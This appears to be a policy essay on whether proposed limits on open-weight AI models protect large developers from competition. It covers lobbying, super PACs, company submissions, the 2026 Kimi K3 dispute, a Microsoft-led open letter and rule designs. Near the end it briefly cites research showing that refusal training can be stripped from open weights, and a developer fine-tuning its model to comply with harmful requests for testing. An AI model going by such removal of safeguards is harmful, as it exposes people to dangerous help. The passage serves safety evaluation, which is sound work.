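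*$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight, says that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft are pushing for a federal law that would block state AI laws. Such a law would probably remove the requirements in California and New York, which fall mainly on the largest developers. If Congress put nothing in their place, those developers would be relieved of a burden that most of their smaller rivals never had. If Congress replaced them with a strict national licence, the law could protect big companies from open-source rivals. The wording of the federal law therefore matters more than the companies' support for it.

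### Money for elections

Election groups usually announce what they want, so their money is easier to interpret than lobbying totals. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up groups of its own, and the New York Times put the combined pledges at $200 million.

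The super PAC Leading the Future wants light national regulation instead of varying state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The act applies only to large developers, so people who spend money to oppose its supporters are not trying to burden small developers.

OpenAI once asked for licensing, but Brockman, its president, has helped pay for a campaign against AI safety laws. He gave his own money, so the donation does not establish OpenAI's position. But it is some evidence against the stronger charge that the company's leaders are united behind strict rules as a way to stop cheaper competitors.

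Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donation is the best candidate for an example of regulatory capture through strict rules, because Anthropic keeps its models closed and is paying to promote regulation. The group's aims included more transparency from frontier developers, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed blocking state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections.

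Transparency rules for frontier developers would apply to Anthropic itself and to few start-ups. Export controls better support the claim that containment proposals protect big technology companies from open-source rivals, because the controls hold back the Chinese laboratories that publish competing models. Anthropic's donation therefore partly supports this claim, although a company that sincerely feared the misuse of AI would want much the same policies.

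Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," as Anthropic's donation shows. POGO also notes that some companies want more oversight. But the early commitments to Leading the Future alone were at least five times Anthropic's donation.

Other political donations are even harder to connect with AI policy. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. Musk owned an AI company, but he also made cars and rockets and had strong views on immigration, so the donation is poor evidence of what he wanted from AI regulation.

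### Evidence that companies seek weaker rules

Researchers have also studied the companies' influence through interviews and news reports. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States and how companies try to bring them about. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals relative to others.

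Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the subjects that officials take up, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. A company that persuaded officials to concentrate on catastrophic misuse might get rules that suited closed models, or it might avoid rules on copyright and privacy by distracting officials from those subjects. With so few interviews, the study is better evidence of how influence might work than of how often it succeeds.

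In a study by Birhane and colleagues, seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They combined what they learned with earlier research to list 27 ways in which companies influence or evade rules, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, paying for research and disregarding existing laws.

The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They had shared 25 of these among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article and marked the methods it described. The readers found 249 instances, and 11 articles contained none.

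Their figures depend heavily on judgment. The two readers initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 articles and recorded no method in common on 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had shared but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The study cannot measure how common capture is, and the researchers do not claim that the methods they recorded caused any particular rule.

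They also use "capture" more broadly than critics who say containment proposals protect big companies. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the methods they found most often were ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in a self-serving way. A company that breaks copyright law may gain an advantage over competitors that obey it, but it has not obtained a rule that keeps them out of the market.

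Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments that companies and officials used into 11 categories, none of which was an argument for stricter rules. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (in 16% of the articles) and that it creates red tape (15%). Others included the national interest, competitiveness and the claim that lawmakers do not understand technology.

This absence is informative because the sample covers the months around the first AI summit in Britain, when warnings about catastrophic risk were especially prominent. But the readers were looking for arguments that excuse capture, so they might have treated a company's call for licensing on safety grounds as ordinary support for regulation and not recorded it. The study therefore gives good reason to think that companies often seek weaker rules, but less reason to think they seldom seek strict ones.

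### Safety expertise as a source of influence

Companies can also influence regulators by knowing more than the regulators do. Yew and Judge (2025) argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety techniques to avoid oversight. For example, a developer might present its own tests as proof that a model is safe and persuade officials to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge argued that companies can also use open-source releases this way. Their paper analyzes how this can work but does not measure how often companies succeed.

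Critics of containment worry that safety arguments will lead to laws that only large companies can comply with. Yew and Judge were concerned that the same arguments would lead to no binding law. In that case, open-weight developers would also be free of legal duties, although a voluntary standard could still hurt them if large customers bought only from developers that met it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the related suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass campaigns and other unsuitable material. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

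Businesses cited less evidence than most other organizations. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities cited almost ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more laws and government documents than companies did. A large company may therefore leave its most detailed legal arguments to an association, where its preferences are harder to identify.

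Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information. They did not record which policies the comments supported, so the study cannot distinguish a company that wanted a strict licence from one that wanted no rule. They also excluded more than 8,000 short comments from individuals, so their results would include a company's ten-page submission but not a volunteer's single paragraph defending open-weight models.

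Comments do not always change rules. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, possibly to show a court that they had considered every objection. Other research finds that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do.

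A company that wanted to use safety tests against open-weight rivals would have little reason to say so in a public comment. It could do more by privately advising officials on how to design the tests. A lobbying disclosure might list the bill that required the tests, but it would not record that advice.

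## What the companies have asked for on open models

Letters to lawmakers and formal submissions are more informative than lobbying totals because companies have to state what they want. The main companies in this dispute sent such documents to policymakers in Brussels and California. They also answered two US consultations, one in early 2024 on open weights and one in early 2025 on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Their best-known requests don't include a general ban on open-weight models. OpenAI came closest, with a proposal aimed at Chinese models.

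### Microsoft and Google

In 2023 Microsoft supported licensing for AI models, while its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, sought exemptions for open-source AI. In May, Microsoft published a blueprint that proposed licensing highly capable models and their data centers, and its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing again at a Senate hearing on September 12. On July 26, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other groups published a paper on the EU's AI Act. They asked that nobody take on legal duties merely by putting open-source AI components in a public repository, and that the rules for large models be proportionate.

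The two requests are compatible if a licence covers only a few very capable models, but they would have conflicted as soon as someone uploaded one of those models to GitHub.

Microsoft's emphasis changed in 2024. In February it published principles that promised developers access to both open and closed models. On November 1, Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, issued a joint statement with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm later helped fund Leading the Future. The four men defended start-ups' freedom to build on open-source AI and argued that governments should regulate only where the benefits exceed the costs. They issued the statement 20 months before Kimi K3, so Microsoft's 2026 campaign was not a sudden reversal.

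Google began publishing its Gemma models in February 2024 and opposed California's SB 1047 that summer. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, it complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It also argued that the company deploying a model is often better placed than the developer to manage the risks of a particular use. Google had sought a similar division of responsibility from the EU. Such a rule would protect open-weight developers, as well as Google, from liability for what others do with their models.

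Google usually releases open-weight versions of its former frontier models 12 to 18 months after their debut, according to SmarterX's *Microsoft Is One of 25 Tech Giants to Back Open-Weight AI*. A limit that covered only the newest capabilities would hardly affect that practice.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first known request in Europe was for lighter treatment of its own product. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME magazine later obtained, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

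In March 2024 OpenAI told the NTIA, the agency running the consultation on open weights, that the American AI industry should include both open-weight models and paid services. It wanted developers to test how much more dangerous other people could make a model by modifying it, and to do so before publishing the model. That test would burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI.

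OpenAI's position shifted after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025. On January 31, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. But on March 13, OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan called DeepSeek state-controlled. It proposed that the countries the United States trusted most with its chips should ban Chinese equipment and models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI did not make clear whether the ban would cover only DeepSeek's own service or also its downloadable weights. A ban on the weights would have removed one of OpenAI's cheapest competitors from many of the world's richest markets.

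In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Anthropic's position has changed less. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that open source is good in most scientific fields and that he saw room for small and medium-sized open models. He worried about frontier models, because a developer cannot moderate a model's use after releasing it. "It's entirely out of our hands," he said, in testimony that SmarterX quotes. He expected frontier models to become seriously risky within two to three years. In a March 2024 essay on testing, Anthropic similarly wrote that most existing models were safe to publish but that tests might show some future ones were not.

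Anthropic at first said it would support SB 1047 only if lawmakers amended it. In July 2024 it asked them to drop the proposed new state agency and to limit penalties where no harm had yet occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes, and on August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. The amendments Anthropic sought would also have eased the burden on open-weight developers. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, the company asked for government testing of American and foreign models and for tighter chip controls.

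Amodei held his view of open models three years before Kimi K3 appeared, so he did not adopt it in response to that competitor. But Anthropic has had a commercial interest in that view the whole time, because it has been selling access to closed models.

### Meta and Nvidia

Meta made the most direct case for open release. In June 2024 it objected that SB 1047 would make developers liable for what others did with their models, which would discourage them from publishing any. Zuckerberg argued in an essay the next month that closing a model would not keep it from China, because spies could steal it. He also wrote that Meta could release its models openly because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Meta repeated the argument about China in its 2025 submission on the Action Plan.

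On July 18, 2025, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act, complaining that parts of the code went far beyond the law. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg qualified his support for openness, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In 2026 Meta kept the weights of its best model, Muse Spark, private, though it still defended the right to release models openly.

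Nvidia has consistently opposed controls on its customers. At the September 2023 hearing where Smith also testified, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, argued that AI software and models were already widely available and that no company or country controlled a chokepoint for AI development. Suleyman called Nvidia's chips such a chokepoint that same month.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

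The Trump administration had considered acting against Chinese models before the summer of 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites anonymous sources on several plans from the year before. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have used supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped both. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

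Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The next day Sacks called K3's results "concerning" and blamed American regulation, including the push for agencies to approve models before release. About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

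On Sunday, July 19, Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." Axios reported the next day that momentum for a ban was growing again.

Reports then appeared that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The company did not explain how open-weight models would fit into that framework.

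Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 proposal for private governance of AI and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the company's position harder to defend. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" on X and predicted that the administration would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese ones, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. *Debate on Open-Weight Models* reports that Sacks replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool" was unacceptable. In the remarks Fierce Network quotes, Ball predicts a policy but does not ask for one. Still, such a prediction from a leading competitor could scare customers away from Chinese models without any change in the law.

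The administration threatened sanctions over distillation that week, but it also defended open models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that large-scale covert copying was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters that he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and described distillation as a technical issue.

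Nearly 200 start-ups and their backers, including the investor Y Combinator, wrote to Trump to warn that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

### The letter of July 24

The larger companies' letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on Friday, July 24. Accounts differ on who led the effort. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credits Jensen Huang of Nvidia with rallying the signatories, while Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft "shepherded" it. Microsoft hosts the text and handled requests to sign, so it did more than an ordinary signatory.

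The letter begins with the case for open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, and extends it to open-weight models. According to the letter, companies and universities could build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier-model prices for routine work. Suppliers of models, chips and cloud computing would have to compete harder, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider.

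The point about customers was already part of Microsoft's sales pitch. On July 16, Nadella had warned businesses that they were paying for AI twice, the second time with the know-how they gave to AI laboratories, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*. The letter presents open weights as a way for an organization to keep what it learns.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they maintain that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights." They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they could not see in a closed one. They add that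 closed models can also be breached, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects many users.

These arguments are strongest for software. The letter does not mention biological weapons, and Amodei thinks a defense against those would take far longer. The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." That standard would be reasonable for most products, but containment advocates fear a first disaster too large to learn from, and the letter does not address that fear.

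The signatories asked policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models." The request for computing power could benefit Microsoft if the government bought it from cloud companies. The signatories did not specify when a restriction would stop being premature. The letter does not mention licences, so Microsoft did not withdraw its 2023 blueprint by signing it.

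Willison was surprised that the letter defended distillation. It calls distillation a widely used technique and opposes sweeping restrictions, but it accepts targeted legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models." Kratsios had made a similar distinction. Because the letter does not define "unlawful," a company could sign it and still ask for sanctions against Moonshot.

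### Who signed, and when

The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir, according to SmarterX. Willison counted 235 by August 2. Microsoft later closed the list at more than 270. The number overstates how many independent organizations signed, because GitHub signed separately from Microsoft, which owns it, and several venture capital firms signed alongside companies they may have invested in. But the list includes many businesses that mainly buy AI, such as DoorDash, Uber and Siemens.

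Google and OpenAI signed after the first group, over the weekend of July 25 and 26, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was "very happy to support this," and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary models. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also signed.

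Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory to decline. In a July 27 statement, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. Anthropic also said the measure in the letter's passage on unlawful distillation was the same one it was asking for. The main disagreement was over whether openness makes AI safer.

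### What the documents establish

OpenAI proposed a ban on some Chinese models in 2025, and Anthropic wants tests, chip controls and action against distillation. The documents do not show that either company asked for a general ban on open-weight models.

The evidence for a private campaign comes mainly from anonymous sources. Five people told the New York Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had been raising concerns with regulators in Washington about Chinese open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report. Its headline says that OpenAI lobbied for restrictions, but the article attributes that lobbying to OpenAI's allies.

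The most serious claim came from a source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories, and an ally could be an investor, a think tank or a lobbyist acting alone.

The reporter Amrith Ramkumar gave a milder account in PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*. He said that leaders at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about the Chinese models and said they wanted "a level playing field." That could mean equal safety tests, which would be hard to object to, or sanctions on a cheaper competitor. Several independent reports make it likely that the two companies raised concerns privately. Sacks's claim that they asked officials to eliminate open-source competition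 remains unproven.

Sacks is also not neutral. He had opposed new AI rules for years, and an investor in AI start-ups can gain when those companies have cheap models to build on.

### What the government has decided

The administration's first decision favored open models. Its August framework for voluntary testing leaves them out, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

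Under the framework, a closed laboratory that takes part has to submit its model for review, while an open-weight developer does not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the framework protected big companies from open-source rivals. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. The framework does not settle what happens to Chinese models, which the government could still restrict through sanctions or its own purchasing rules.

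The White House has not treated open-weight AI as a priority to protect either. Stan (2026) reported on August 20, in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, that open-weight AI was missing from a list of 15 technologies the White House considers critical to national security.

Later action focused on chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule may weaken or delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but it does not stop American businesses from downloading one. Zhou found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation as of mid-October. Anthropic therefore got more of what it wanted on chips than on distillation or testing.

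### How far the positions follow the money

Most of the companies' positions fit their commercial interests, but each of the closed laboratories has also acted against its own.

| Company | What fits its interest | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Leading the defense of open weights, which bring business to Azure | Criticizing reliance on a few closed models while owning a large stake in OpenAI |
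| Google | Opposing liability for developers | Signing the letter without asking for a limit that would protect Gemini |
| OpenAI | Proposing a ban on some Chinese models | Publishing its own open-weight models and signing the letter |
| Anthropic | Seeking action against distillation, refusing to sign | Opposing a ban, supporting an official power to block its own models |
| Meta | Opposing liability for what others do with its models | Defending open release after closing its best model |
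| Nvidia | Defending open weights and opposing chip controls | Little or nothing |

OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. It signed only after the dispute had become public, and the letter did not require it to do anything. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have signed partly because it fears a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, just after the order that took Anthropic's models off the market. A ban on Kimi would have helped OpenAI's sales, but it would also have strengthened a power that officials could later use against OpenAI.

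Anthropic's refusal is easier to read as sincere, because a company that wanted to restrict its competitors quietly could have signed a letter that left room for action on distillation. Anthropic instead disagreed openly and took the criticism. Even if the refusal was sincere, Anthropic's three measures would not be neutral, because they would slow the companies that compete with it on price.

Microsoft's campaign is strong evidence against the broadest charge, that containment serves the big technology companies as a group. Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the largest, led the opposition to one of the main containment proposals, and Amazon and Google joined them. A more defensible charge is that limits on open-weight models would mainly protect OpenAI and Anthropic, along with any share of their profits that goes to the larger companies that invested in them.

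The campaign is much weaker evidence of Microsoft's principles, because it suits Azure, the company's cloud business, and the letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing anything. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, joked that he could not wait for Microsoft to open-source Windows and Office. Microsoft can also defend open weights while seeking other rules that would favor it, such as the data center licenses it requested in 2023, since it could benefit from people running open models on its own licensed servers.

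### Has Suleyman changed his mind?

Suleyman does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or repeated his 2023 warning about open source since he joined Microsoft in March 2024. His recent interviews have dealt mainly with other dangers. In September 2026 he called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, *Microsoft AI chief*, 2026). On November 30 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). That rule would apply to both open and closed models.

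In April 2025 his division, Microsoft AI, released the weights of a powerful model, MAI-DS-R1. It is a version of DeepSeek's R1, retrained to answer questions the Chinese original avoided and to reduce harmful responses. The release is consistent with what he said in 2023, when he welcomed the open models of the day and worried about models at least 100 times larger. The biggest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, or 40 times as many, so by that rough measure even K3 is smaller than the models that worried him.

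Microsoft's letter conflicts with Suleyman's earlier view on timing. In 2023 he agreed with Wiblin that restrictions should start early, before the dangerous models arrived, but Microsoft now asks the government to avoid premature restrictions. Suleyman may have changed his mind, or he may still disagree with his employer on this point. Microsoft signed as a company, so its signature isn't evidence of his current view.

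## Replies to the charge, and rules that would favour incumbents less

In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Suleyman raised the main objection to his own position on open release. He said the argument did not sound good coming from someone who had raised so much money, because he could seem to be "just reinforcing my own success." He called this "a bit of a total conflict of interest," but said he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he agreed with him and did not run an AI company.

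### What a conflict of interest proves

A conflict of interest is a reason to give less weight to claims that listeners have to take on trust, but it does not refute an argument they can check. If Suleyman says he has seen plans for the next models and finds them frightening, listeners must rely on his honesty and judgment. They can test for themselves a claim that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, whoever made it.

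A speaker's financial interest can make their testimony weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that society needs a limit on open release. An executive who would profit from the limit might call for it 90% of the time if society needs it and 80% of the time if it does not. Hearing the executive call for the limit should raise the listener's estimate only to about 33%. An independent expert might call for it 70% of the time if society needs it and 20% of the time if it does not, so hearing the expert call for it should raise the estimate from 30% to 60%.

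So Suleyman was right to want other advocates for containment. His commercial interest matters most when judging his forecast that future models will give individuals the power of states, because outsiders cannot easily check that forecast.

An advocate's interest also matters when governments decide who should run the rules, because they can accept the case for slowing AI without letting the advocate set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes serious harm from AI more likely, and he wants regulation. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

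### Advocates with no commercial stake

Many supporters of AI rules do not sell AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, repeats Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. A Tech Policy Press article argues that developers should have to reduce their models' risks whether or not they publish the weights. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during Britain's 2023 AI summit, noted that challengers to the leading AI companies were also asking governments to intervene.

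These advocates may still depend on the industry for their facts. The developer of an unreleased model chooses which outsiders can test it and what to show them. An academic may therefore repeat a laboratory's view in good faith. When several experts rely on the same laboratory's data, their agreement adds little to the evidence one of them could give.

The problem is smaller when outsiders can do the experiments themselves. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its models' weights, cites several studies of how easily people can bypass or remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. It says researchers understand this weakness only because they could study open weights directly. Some of the best independent evidence for restricting open-weight models therefore comes from research on those models. A strict limit on publishing weights would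 leave regulators more dependent on what closed laboratories report about their own models.

### A market that is already concentrated

Containment advocates can also reply that a few companies would dominate AI even without safety rules. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, expects the industry to become less competitive because large technology companies control computing power, data, models and distribution channels. In a post that The Code reproduced, Amodei likewise said that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation.

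Kahn compares AI with other regulated industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its rules on food safety and labor. The car industry is more concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason.

This reply shows that safety rules did not create the concentration, but another barrier could still do harm. On the concentration index used in the GDPR research, losing one firm raises the score of a market with 50 equal firms from 200 to 204. In a market with five equal firms, which AI development more closely resembles, losing one raises the score from 2,000 to 2,500.

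Innovation can also slow when a market loses its last few challengers. Corrigan gives the example of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, whose laboratories invented the answering machine and the speakerphone. AT&T kept both off the market because it feared they would damage its existing business. A competitor able to enter the market would have given it a reason to sell them.

How much an extra barrier matters depends on its type. If training a frontier model costs $140 million, as estimated earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a $5 million audit adds less than 4% and would probably deter few companies that could afford the training. A ban on publishing weights could hurt challengers much more, because giving away a model is one of the main ways they can win users from companies with more money and customers.

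### Catastrophe and concentrated control

The most important reply is that preventing a catastrophe can be worth some loss of competition, just as few people would want a competitive market in smallpox samples. But concentrated control of AI is itself dangerous, as some advocates of regulation admit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves." He noted that they control large data centers and frontier models, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Sacks has the same fear but draws the opposite policy conclusion. Kahn reports that he calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize."

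The earlier test for a limit on releasing weights compared the harm it prevents with the value people lose. Adding the danger of concentrated control gives:

s × H > B + C

H is again the expected harm from release, s is the share of that harm the rule prevents, and B is the ordinary loss, such as higher prices. C is the expected harm from any extra concentration of power that the rule causes.

Suppose open release creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. H, the expected harm, is then $1 billion a year. If the rule prevents 30% of that and costs customers $100 million a year, it is justified only if C, the expected harm from concentrating power, is below $200 million a year. If an abuse of concentrated power would also cost $1 trillion, the rule must raise the yearly chance of one by less than 1 in 5,000. If the original disaster is ten times less likely, the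 rule prevents only $30 million of expected harm a year, which is less than it costs customers, so it isn't justified even if C is zero.

Nobody can measure either probability from past cases, but there is better evidence on the share of harm that a rule could prevent. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and that most of the capable open models are Chinese. An American rule might therefore only delay attackers until a Chinese developer published a similar model.

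If the delay were three months and defenders needed two years to fix the weaknesses a new model exposed, the rule would prevent about an eighth of the harm. In the example above, preventing that harm would be worth $125 million a year, only $25 million more than the cost to customers. The rule would then be justified only if it raised the chance of an abuse of power by less than 1 in 40,000. An international rule might prevent far more harm, but it could also concentrate more power.

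People who disagree about containment may therefore disagree about any of these estimates. A rule that prevents the same harm with less effect on competition is easier to justify whichever estimates they use.

### Eight ways to change the rules

A safety rule can favour some firms by imposing a fixed cost, restricting access to an input such as chips, or setting a condition that one business model cannot meet. The table shows how eight proposed designs would affect each of these.

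| Design | Fixed cost | Access to inputs | Conditions a business model cannot meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold by capability | Spares weaker models | No effect | Spares harmless open-weight models |
| Publicly funded testing | Removes most of it | No effect | No effect |
| Independent evaluators | May increase it | No effect | Helps if they judge open models fairly |
| Safe harbor for open weights | No effect | Gives smaller firms models to build on | No effect |
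| Staged access | Adds the cost of monitoring | Makes chips more necessary | Offers an alternative to a ban |
| Public computing resources | Little effect | Supplies chips | No effect |
| Conditions on cooperation | Little effect | Prevents joint refusals to supply | Keeps closed laboratories from setting standards alone |
| Expiry date | Limits how long it lasts | Limits how long a restriction lasts | Limits how long a condition lasts |

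### Thresholds, tests and evaluators

A capability threshold applies the full rules only to models that can do something dangerous, whatever they cost to train. It frees a small company with a harmless model from most of the rules and lets a large company publish such a model too. But a company must still run at least a quick test to find out whether the full rules apply. All three channels still apply to models above the threshold.

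Lawmakers must also decide whether the threshold should rise as the best models improve. Amodei says Anthropic has argued for stricter tests on frontier models than on those behind them, which would help challengers, including open-weight developers. A rising threshold works well for a danger that fades as defenders catch up. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears, so a fixed threshold is safer for that ability.

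Public funding would remove most of the cost of testing. Sacks's objection that AI models would wait in "long queues" would still apply, because a free test is little help to a start-up that runs out of money before its turn. Lawmakers could let developers release their models if the testers missed a deadline. That would protect start-ups, but it might allow the release of a dangerous model whenever the testers were short of staff.

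Another problem is that a company paying for its own audit can look for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping," according to The Decoder. This would make audits more trustworthy but not cheaper. A levy on revenue could make them cheaper. At a rate of 0.05%, a company earning $20 million a year would pay $10,000, and Anthropic would pay about $32 million at the $65 billion annual pace that Kahn cites from Bloomberg.

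Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators based inside the company. This arrangement is harder to adapt to a small company, because two evaluators would hardly be noticeable at a large laboratory, but an office of 40 people would have one for every 20 employees.

A fair evaluation also has to test for the right thing. Thinking Machines gave four outside organizations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. It also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks compared with existing open-weight models. Inkling could therefore pass a test of marginal risk without any lasting safeguards, but it would fail a test that required working safeguards on every copy, however harmless it was.

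### Staged access

A developer can widen access in stages instead of choosing between a full release and none. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with a monitored service for a few users, then opens the service to the public, and may end with published weights. In between, customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still monitor them and revoke their access. Trusted researchers can examine the weights before anyone else gets them. The company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage.

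Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that openness is a separate question for each part of an AI system, including the training data, the code, the weights and the records of how people use it. A developer could publish the code and some of the data while keeping dangerous weights private. Outsiders could then check more of the developer's work, but a business that needed its own copy of the model still couldn't get one.

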